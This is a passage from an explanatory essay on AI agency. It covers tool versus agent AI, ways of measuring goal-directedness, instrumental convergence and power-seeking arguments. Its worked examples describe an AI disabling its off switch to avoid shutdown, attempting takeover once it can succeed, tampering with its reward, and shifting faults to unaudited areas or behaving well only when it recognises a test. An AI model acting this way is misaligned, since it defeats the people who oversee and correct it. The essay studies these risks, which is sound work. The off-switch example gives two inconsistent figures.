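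Armstrong's later essay, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), makes a simpler argument:

1. A user asks a tool for the best realistic plan to reach some goal.
2. The best plan makes the most effective use of the user's resources, such as money, energy and influence.
3. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user has.
4. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

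The title is misleading, because the tool does not have to want anything. It only has to search well and include itself among the available resources. A plan that never mentions an agent could have the same effect by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

One commenter replied that a user could ask for a million paperclips "and stop". The tool would then not recommend creating an agent that went on making paperclips, because that would break the instruction. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after giving its advice and still have advised people to make it an agent. Both points are sound, but the commenter's limit applies to the task rather than to the tool. It might rule out an agent with an open-ended goal, but it would not rule out one that made exactly a million paperclips by harmful means.

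Armstrong's argument does not show that anyone would follow such advice. A user who saw a plan to give the AI control of a factory could refuse it. The danger is greater if the user does not realise that the plan would give the AI control, or sees nothing wrong with that. Armstrong told a commenter that the real question was how far his toy example applied to real systems.

### Bostrom's four types

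Chapter 10 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares four types of system. The table draws on two summaries of that chapter, the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* and the notes *From Superinelligence*.

| Type | What it does | Can people confine it? | A particular problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Yes | It gives its operator great power and little protection against foolish use |
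| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Partly | It must understand what the operator means |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-range objectives | No | Its designers have to get it right the first time |
| Tool | Does its work without being designed to pursue goals | Perhaps | A powerful search could lead to agent-like behaviour that nobody planned for |

An AI that gives only advice may still have goals. An oracle, for example, may be an agent that can act only by answering questions. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not a captive AI of this kind, because it would have no motivations to restrain.

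Bostrom did not think the oracle was clearly the safest type and the sovereign the most dangerous. Each type could more or less do the work of the others. For example, an oracle can design a sovereign if someone asks it how to build one. An oracle also does what its operator wants, even if the operator is a would-be dictator. Nobody could hijack a sovereign once it was running, which would be an advantage if its designers had given it good goals.

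He also thought that building an agent openly could be safer than trying to avoid building one. If a system keeps its values separate from its beliefs, its designers know where to look for the criteria it will use to judge plans. A tool that became agent-like by accident would have no separate place for those criteria, and its designers might have taken no precautions. This argument assumes that an AI's values and beliefs can be cleanly separated, much as Karnofsky assumed that calculating could be separated from acting.

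### Which objections depend on goals?

Some of these dangers require a system with goals of its own. Armstrong suggested that developers might be unable to create a superintelligent tool without giving it goals at some stage, and that fragments of those goals could survive. Over many conversations, such a system might slant its answers towards an outcome no user had asked for. Tallinn's worry that a program might seize hardware to answer a hard question also assumes that the program treats getting the answer as a goal to pursue by any available means. A system with no goals and no ability to act, as Karnofsky described, would avoid both problems.

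Other dangers can arise from a powerful search alone, even if the tool has no goal of getting people to follow its advice. The tool can find a plan that satisfies the request but has terrible side effects, which the user may not notice. It can also find that the most effective plan is to create an agent. Misuse doesn't require the tool to have goals either, since the user supplies them.

The patient's case is harder to classify. The program has no goal that lasts beyond the question, but while it answers, it steers the patient towards an outcome. Under the definition used here, that is a small amount of goal-directed behaviour, and it could be enough to kill someone. Developers could prevent this steering by having the program choose plans without regard to how its own messages would affect people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has more recently proposed a similar kind of indifference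 in Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what is true and have no preference about what happens.

Even with that indifference, bad advice would do harm if people followed it without checking. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Anyone can test a solution to a Rubik's Cube, and a laboratory can test a new protein before a patient receives it, even if no one understands how the AI designed it. The chapter notes *From Superintelligence* suggest asking an untrusted oracle questions whose answers are easy to check, and comparing the answers of several oracles. But people cannot test some advice, such as a plan to reorganise the world economy, before deciding whether to adopt it.

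Asking the system to describe a plan's results in advance helps less than it seems to. The guide *Superintelligence 15* points out that a preview has to leave out nearly everything about the future. If the AI has misunderstood what people value, its preview may leave out the details that matter to them. Reading and approving plans also takes time, so people in a hurry have a reason to skip it. If people approve every plan without being able to judge it, the system decides what happens much as an agent would, though more slowly.

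### What Karnofsky said later

Karnofsky had relied partly on the fact that few AI specialists seemed worried about the problem the institute worked on. He guessed that this was because of the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that this guess was wrong. After getting to know people in the field, he concluded that no academic discipline had the relevant expertise. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that he saw no AI researchers use an argument like his when they responded to Bostrom's book. That made him doubt that the distinction was important at all.

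He also gave two technical reasons. First, he thought reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for successful actions, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. A system trained this way may go straight from a situation to an action, without producing a list of scored options that programmers could display instead of having the system act. Second, modern machine learning makes it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its results, and his original argument had assumed that people would usually be able to.

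These reasons weaken his claims that a tool-AGI is feasible and that it is the likely default. They do less to weaken his claim that a tool-AGI would be safer if someone did build one, and he wrote that the approach still had some potential. A 2023 forum post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, revisited his forecast about the default, which has turned out partly right. A language model on its own only gives answers, much as he expected of advanced software. But developers connected such models to programs that act on the answers without waiting for the high confidence in safety that he thought they would want first.

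## Is being an agent a matter of kind or of degree?

Karnofsky divided programs into tools and agents, whereas Herd called agency a spectrum. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of a spectrum in AI to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak sense of agency from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense works autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger sense adds human-like properties such as belief and intention. Some researchers now describe agency as both a matter of degree and a matter of kind. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) write of AI that exercises "some degree of agency" but also contrast such AI with "passive" AI.

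If agency were a matter of kind, an inspector could sort AI systems into two groups and apply different rules to each. If it is a matter of degree, someone has to measure it and decide how much of it warrants different rules.

### Agency as a way of predicting behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and desires. He compared two views. One is that having a belief is an objective internal fact, like having a virus. The other is that it depends partly on interpretation, like having style or talent. Dennett took a position between them, arguing that beliefs are real patterns but that we can see them only by using a certain method of prediction.

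He called this method the intentional stance. We assume that the system is rational, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from physics or from knowledge of its design. *The Intentional Stance*, a Lancaster University course page, explains that something is an intentional system if this stance predicts its behaviour successfully and most efficiently. A good chess computer qualifies, because expecting it to find a strong move works better than tracing its calculations.

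*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation. It describes a "device" by how it responds to each input, and an "agent" by a goal that it mostly takes the best actions to reach. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The case for the agent description is much stronger for the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, because describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while its goal can be stated in one short sentence.

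To compare the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be for an agent (A) and for a device (D), averaging over many possible agents and devices. If the two were equally likely beforehand, then:

```
P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)
```

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device description did. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it moved at random, it had a 92% chance of being a device, but only because the method allows no third option, and neither description explained the path well.

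The score, between 0 and 1, measures how well one description fits relative to the other, not how much agency the system has. A score of 0.5 means that the two fit equally well. The score also depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device until the researchers included agents that sometimes change goals, and then it scored as almost certainly an agent.

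*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett and AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it will make to treat future systems as agents, instead of arguing about whether they will "be agents". This avoids a dispute about words. But a description that predicts a system's behaviour in ordinary circumstances may fail in unfamiliar ones, which often matter most for safety.

### Agency as a response to consequences

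*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will stop the water as well as a plug would, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because that method considers only what a system actually does.

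Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. When the mouse chooses a direction, it has a 75% chance of moving that way and a 25% chance of slipping the other way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way 75% of the time, choosing right would give it only a 30% chance, so a mouse that had learned about the change and wanted the cheese would choose left.

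A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished system usually does not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different system if actions had had different effects.

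The test can reveal influence that is easy to miss. Designers of a recommendation system might reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that it gains nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this may not work, because if the designers fit the model to data from past users, the recommendations will still depend on their effect on users' opinions.

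This account gives a yes-or-no answer, but the answer depends on how someone models the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a variable can change which parts count as decisions or goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, add that their procedure can find an agent in one diagram of a mouse and none in another, even though both describe essentially the same situation.

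### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares two ways of predicting a system's choices, one assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal and the other that it chooses at random. Since an agent may pursue a goal badly, they model each level of success it could have, using the most random behaviour that would achieve that level so that they assume nothing else about the agent. A "rationality parameter", β, distinguishes these models. When β is zero, the predicted choices are random, and as β rises, the better option becomes more likely.

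The score comes from whichever model predicts the system best:

```
MEG = max over m of  E[ sum over decisions of ( log m(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ]
```

Here m(d | o) is the probability that model m gives to d, the option the system chose after observing o. There are n options, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The score is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

Suppose a mouse can move towards the cheese or away from it. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28.

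| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.28 |
| Never | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and report scores of 0.69 for the mouse that always gets the cheese and 0.19 for the one that moves towards it 80% of the time. Dividing by 0.693 converts these to bits and gives the same results, apart from rounding. A mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give avoidance a negative score.

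The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options. Ten two-way choices allow up to 10 bits, so a system with a high score on a long task is not necessarily more goal-directed than one with a lower score on a short task. The score is better understood as the amount of evidence that the system is steering towards the goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier by enlarging the target area on a grid from one square to three. The score for the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more ways of behaving succeeded. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The system always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better.

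Investigators therefore have to choose which outcomes to measure. If the outcome is the system's own output, any rule that always gives the same output for the same input gets the highest possible score, because some goal fits it perfectly. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Investigators can also miss a goal entirely if they choose the wrong outcome.

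Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Wandering at random is as good as any other strategy there, so the mouse's behaviour cannot show whether it wants cheese. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, which is reasonable for a measure of evidence but doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.

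Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or simply food, and it would take the same path in all three cases. A coding agent that passes every test may be steering towards working software or towards passing tests. Testers could find out which by creating a situation where the two goals require different actions, but they would first have to think of both goals. Measurement is therefore incomplete, but it isn't arbitrary, because once someone has specified the goal and the possible outcomes, other people can repeat the calculation and get the same result.

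### Agency as a combination of properties

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as a yes-or-no property. They list four characteristics that increase it, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
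- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its developers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

A researcher reviewing the literature with a search engine has to write the queries, choose the papers and take notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. In Karnofsky's distinction, a system that carries out a plan instead of reporting it has greater directness of impact, but the other three properties stay much the same.

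Chan and colleagues also say that many factory robots are autonomous but lack agency, because they work within narrow limits and affect only what they are making. This is hard to reconcile with their refusal to draw a line between agents and other systems. A robot that welds a car without human help acts directly on the world, so by their list it seems to have at least a little agency.

If agency has several dimensions, it may be impossible to rank two systems by how agentic they are. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight dimensions in *Agency from a causal perspective*, including how many options a system has, how much influence it has, how well it adapts and how coherently it pursues a goal. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. But AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than a human and has far fewer options, so which is more agentic depends on how much weight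 we give each dimension.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the list to three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the means to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

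Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three pillars to pose the danger of people losing control of it, so removing any one would prevent most such risks. Their claim does not cover misuse. If they are right, the effect of increasing one pillar depends on the other two. Internet access adds little danger to a spam filter, but could add a great deal to a highly capable system with goals of its own. The physicist Anthony Aguirre also bases a proposal for regulation on a combination of three properties.

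### One language model in four set-ups

Suppose a developer uses a language model in four ways. As a raw text predictor, it only continues the text it receives. As a chat assistant, it has had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. As a coding agent, it works in a loop with software tools but asks a person to approve each change. As an unattended agent, it has the same tools and works overnight without asking for approval. Only the move from text predictor to chat assistant changes the model itself, while the later moves change the software around it and its permissions.

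The table applies each account to these set-ups. Bengio and colleagues themselves discuss the text predictor and the effect of further training, but the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Set-up | Does describing it by a goal help (Dennett, Orseau)? | Does it adapt to consequences (Kenton)? | Which properties does it have (Chan)? | Which pillars are present (Bengio)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
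| Raw text predictor | Borderline | The training process does; the fixed model may not | A measurable training objective, but little direct impact | Intelligence |
| Chat assistant | Yes | Yes, if the conversation mentions them | More goal-directedness; the user still acts | Intelligence and goal-directedness, with few affordances |
| Coding agent that asks approval | Yes | Yes, when it sees the results of its commands | Underspecification and planning, with less direct impact | All three, though approval limits affordances |
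| Unattended agent | Yes | Yes, in the same way | All four | All three, with more affordances |

The accounts differ on whether the text predictor is goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues say it is not, because it learns to match the distribution of human text and does not favour one outcome in the world over another. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, it is goal-directed to some degree, since its developers trained it on a measurable objective. The intentional stance gives no clear answer, because "it continues text as a person would" can describe either a goal or a response to an input. Bengio and colleagues add that scaffolding can make even this model behave like an agent. The prompt states a goal, and the model writes what a person with that goal would probably write next.

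Language models also complicate the claim that a trained system usually cannot adapt. If someone tells a coding agent that a familiar command now deletes files instead of copying them, the agent will probably stop using it, even though nobody has retrained the model. The agent may therefore pass the test on its own, without its training process.

The accounts differ most clearly on what changes when a system no longer needs approval to act. For Chan and colleagues, its directness of impact increases, and for Bengio and colleagues, its affordances increase. But a system can steer towards the same goal with or without a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer approves a fixed share of proposals, whatever they contain, and nothing happens when a proposal is rejected. An agent that proposes the goal option 80% of the time has a MEG score of 0.28 whether the reviewer approves nine proposals in ten or one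 in ten. The reviewer reduces the difference the agent makes to the outcome, but this is equivalent to rescaling the value of outcomes, which does not change the score. The score drops to zero only if the reviewer rejects everything.

So a system can become much more powerful without becoming more goal-directed. A real reviewer also reacts to what a proposal says, which gives an agent another way to influence the outcome. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose actions a human can override, and conclude that it would generally do worse if it ignored what it knew about how the overriding works. A coding agent, for example, might learn to present its changes in whatever form reviewers accept most readily. Approval would then be a weaker safeguard, even though the reviewer still had the final say.

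Approval can also fail without such adaptation. *(No) Separation of Concerns* discusses whether a developer who approves a large set of changes has meaningful control over them. While adding a feature, a coding agent may decide how long to store users' data or whether to record personal details in a log. If the developer approves the whole set without noticing these choices, perhaps nobody made them deliberately. In that case, an agent that asks for approval has in practice almost as much freedom as an unattended one.

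### How a matter of degree can have a threshold

These accounts give good reasons to treat agency as a matter of degree, but they do not refute Herd's claim that agentic AGI is a separate problem. Like the mass of the growing lump of uranium, agency can increase by degrees and still have a threshold beyond which different safeguards are necessary. The threshold may depend on the safeguard as well as the system, so the same amount of agency might defeat one safeguard but not another.

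Bengio and colleagues give one reason to expect a threshold. They argue that an AI intent on its own survival might cooperate with people while it was too weak to overpower them, but probably only until it had the abilities it needed to take over. The models behind MEG can show how sudden the change would be. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system, a failed one 0 and continued cooperation 0.6. If the chance of success is s, the probability that the system attempts a takeover is:

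```
P(attempt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (s − 0.6)))
```

If the system steers weakly, with β at 2, an increase in the chance of success from 50% to 70% raises the probability of an attempt from 45% to 55%. With β at 100, the same increase raises it from less than 0.01% to more than 99.99%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a gradual improvement in ability can cause an abrupt change in behaviour, especially in a more goal-directed system. This assumes that the system compares these outcomes and has goals that conflict with people's.

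Bengio and colleagues also point out that AI is already superhuman at some tasks and weak at others, so there may be no definite moment when it becomes AGI. Risk might instead rise steadily as abilities such as persuasion and hacking improve. Different safeguards could then fail at different times, with no single point that divides tools from dangerous agents.

Researchers have begun to measure how goal-directed current models are, but finding a threshold also requires testing the safeguards. The most direct evidence would come from trying one safeguard, such as auditing, on a series of systems that differ mainly in one property, such as how far ahead they plan. If the share of problems that auditors missed rose gradually along the series, they could compensate by auditing more, but if they suddenly began to miss nearly all of them, they would need a different safeguard beyond that point.

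Steady improvement can look sudden in such tests when success requires many steps. A system that completes each of ten steps 70% of the time finishes the task only about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. This jump matters for safety if a harmful act needs all ten steps, but it reflects growing skill and would occur whether the system or its user had chosen the goal.

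To find out whether goals are responsible, testers could apply Kenton and colleagues' idea by changing the safeguard itself. They might tell a coding agent that auditors will check one folder and ignore another, then later swap the two. A faulty tool would keep making the same mistakes in the same places. If the problems moved to whichever folder the auditors were ignoring, the system would be adapting to the audit. Testers should also examine the training process. Developers who retrain a model after every failed audit may unintentionally select for faults that audits miss, even if the finished model never responds to an audit.

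The case for a threshold would be weaker if, as systems became more goal-directed, the problems stayed the same and limits on permissions worked just as well.

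## Why would an AI with goals be more dangerous than a faulty tool?

The main reason to expect new problems from goal-directed systems is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. In a standard example, which *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats, an AI's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would still have a reason to acquire as many computers as it could and to remove anything that might stop it, because both would let it calculate more digits.

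Bostrom's list of such goals includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats most of these as ways of gaining power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

### The argument in five premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the idea to highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world. These systems also have "strategic awareness", meaning that their model includes such things as what would happen if people tried to switch them off. AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness, because its model contains only a Go board.

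Drawing on all three writers, we can state the argument like this:

1. The system has goals that reach beyond the task in hand.
2. It understands its situation, including the fact that people can switch it off or retrain it.
3. Staying on and gaining resources would help with most goals it could have.
4. Its goals differ somewhat from those of the people in charge.
5. It is capable enough to succeed if it resists them.

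If all five premises are true, the system will tend to resist human control and could gain lasting power over people. Carlsmith's own version of the argument has six premises and also covers what people will choose to build and deploy. Carlsmith first estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, then raised the estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded them only for hiding or for spotting the other team, yet the hiders learned to lock the blocks and ramps in place so that the seekers could not use them. This supports the third premise in a simple system, because the objects were useful for winning and the agents learned to control them. But Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much the agents planned, and that nobody was trying to discourage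 this behaviour.

For the fourth premise, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to treat the keys as a goal too, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its developers had rewarded what they wanted, but the agent had learned a slightly different goal.

### When disabling the switch pays

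Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to a system and being shut down is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that people will shut it down before it finishes, and disabling its off switch would reduce the value it gets by 1.

```
leave the switch alone:  0.8 × 10 = 8
disable the switch:      10 − 1   = 9
```

Suppose an AI system values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down first at 0, and the chance of shutdown is 20%. Leaving its off switch alone is then worth 8 on average, while disabling it is worth 10 if doing so loses nothing. A system that picks the option with the higher value disables the switch. If disabling it took away 3, that option would be worth only 7, and the system would leave the switch alone. In general, the system disables the switch when the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of finishing, which is 2 here, is greater than the value lost by disabling it.

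The system would have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it didn't fear death or feel hostile to people, because shutdown would leave its task unfinished. The same calculation applies to resources. If extra computers cost 1 and removed the 20% risk of failure, they would be worth acquiring too.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the argument depends on each. For the row about time, suppose the risk of shutdown is 2% a day, or about 20% over 11 days.

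| Change to the example | Leave the switch | Disable it | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | |
| The task takes one day instead of 11 | 9.8 | 9 | Goals that reach far ahead |
| The system does not know that people can shut it down | 10, by its own estimate | 9 | Understanding its situation |
| The system values being shut down at 6 instead of 0 | 9.2 | 9 | Goals that differ from ours |
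| Disabling fails 15% of the time and leads to shutdown | 8 | 7.5 | Ability to succeed |

Any one of these changes is enough to make the system leave the switch alone, so the argument holds only if all of its premises are true. Developers can therefore intervene in several ways. They could give the system only short tasks or make tampering riskier. They could also try to make it value shutdown as much as success, so that it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. But if it valued shutdown more than success, it would have a reason to get itself shut down.

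The third premise is the hardest to remove, because almost any task requires the system to keep running until the task is done. Even a small disagreement between the system and its users could matter, because a system that puts slightly too much weight on finishing could disable its off switch if doing so were easy.

The example also assumes that the system considers disabling the switch. Carlsmith thinks training might produce systems that plan towards a bad objective without considering plans to gain power. But such a system would have to ignore a useful option it could recognise, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance". *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the related point that an attempt to take over is rational only if the AI sees a realistic chance of success.

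### Why tests work better on faults

A tool's fault may be hard to find, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone is looking. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with a capable AI system that works against people's efforts to stop it.

This difference affects how much testers can learn. Suppose a fault shows up in 10% of runs. The chance that it stays hidden through 50 tests is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Now suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and behaves well in the rest. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it misbehaves in only 1% of tests, and its chance of passing all 50 is about 60%. If it recognises every test, it always passes, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

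Independent checks lose value in a similar way. If three reviewers each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand gets past all of them. But a system that knew what each reviewer looked for could choose an action that all three would miss.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on this contrast to argue that a system trained only to predict would be safe. The paper considers harms that would occur only if the system underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the proposed training would not reward it. A system with a goal, however, could have a reason to coordinate its errors.

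However, behaviour can defeat a test without any planning. In an example Carlsmith recounts, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms could replicate. His program tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and pause replication there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some got through.

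The test favoured organisms that happened to pass, without any of them planning it, and retraining an AI after failed audits might have the same effect. But this kind of selection needs many rounds of testing, whereas a system that plans might work out how to pass a test it has never taken. How far current models do this is an empirical question.

### When the goal is the reward itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that rewarding an advanced agent for exactly what its developers want can still fail to prevent conflict, because the agent has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives.

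Suppose a city rewards an AI for clean air, as measured by a sensor. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI considers two explanations of its rewards. Either they depend on the air, or they depend on the number that the sensor sends.
2. While the sensor works properly, every reward fits both explanations.
3. The AI can find out more by changing the number directly. If the reward follows the number, the AI no longer needs clean air to get it.
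4. People would want to repair the sensor, so an AI that seeks as much reward as possible has a reason to stop them and to secure the energy it needs to keep the rewards coming.

In reward tampering, a system takes control of the process that provides its reward. It begins like the cleaning robot that covers its camera, but the AI then protects its control of the reward. The task may be modest, but the rewards can continue indefinitely, so the AI acquires a goal that reaches far beyond the task. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. That conclusion depends on the paper's assumptions about the agent.

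One important assumption is that the agent plans to maximise reward, but training might not produce such an agent. Carlsmith points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception because they care about other things. A trained system might likewise care about something that was only correlated with reward during training. This particular argument would then not apply, though the system's goals could still conflict with ours.

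Developers may also be able to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, examines when tampering becomes an instrumental goal and describes designs that prevent this. Cohen and colleagues discuss remedies such as having the agent plan only a short way ahead or imitate people, but have concerns about each. Tampering is therefore a danger of some agent designs rather than a consequence of having any goal.

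### Does rationality require goals?

Some people have tried to show that rationality implies having goals. If someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, a trader can charge them a penny for each swap until they are back to the fruit they started with. Theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The argument is that a highly capable AI would avoid obvious losses, so it would behave consistently and therefore pursue goals.

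The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches at random, for example, maximises a function that scores exactly those twitches 1 and everything else 0. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that consistency does not logically require goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they measured goal-directedness.

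In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that consistency can still push a system towards pursuing goals. For example, a system might mostly work towards certain results but waste effort on choices that undo each other. Removing these inconsistencies would make it more goal-directed and better at achieving those results.

This reply helps only if the system is already pursuing results in the world. Training may produce such a system, because developers who reward finished tasks favour systems that finish them. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but did not think the theorems proved it.

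Grace has also questioned how goal-directed a useful system needs to be. A firm might want an AI project manager to find another supplier when one goes bankrupt. That takes some flexibility, but the AI does not need to consider everything that would make the project more likely to succeed, such as deceiving the firm's directors. The argument that an AI would seek power depends on the system searching much more widely for ways to reach its goal.

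### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that seemed to give instrumental convergence a firmer basis. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards usually counting for less. They define the agent's power in a state as, roughly, how much reward we would expect it to be able to collect from there if we did not know which states it values.

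One way to make "most goals" precise is to take a set of rewards and assign them to the states in every possible order. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of two places. The three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which is worth what. Shutting down is best in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on.

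The theorem generalises this to any case where one action leads to a set of futures that contains a copy of everything another action leads to. At least as many of the possible rankings of these futures then favour the action with more options. Because shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single future, most rankings favour avoiding it.

Thorstad argues that this tells us little about the AI people will actually build. Training does not choose goals at random, so counting the possible goals does not show how likely each one is. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, the person would prefer to rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of assigning the values favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

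The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had ten states and the room still had two, the best outcome would be in Dreamland in ten of 12 cases. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would therefore go there, and developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sensible agent would instead see little difference between counting sheep and being switched off, we can't rely on the number of outcomes to predict what it will do.

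Even if an agent avoids shutdown, the theorem does not show that the agent will harm anyone. Power here means being well placed to reach one's goals, which could be benign, such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Tarsney was responding to an earlier form of this critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof, and offers a more limited one. It concerns an agent that maximises expected utility, when we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers. If one choice leaves open every outcome that another does, and others too, the agent is more likely than not to take it. It may even give something up or accept a risk to do so. Survival is usually such a choice, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get much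 the same result as if someone had destroyed it.

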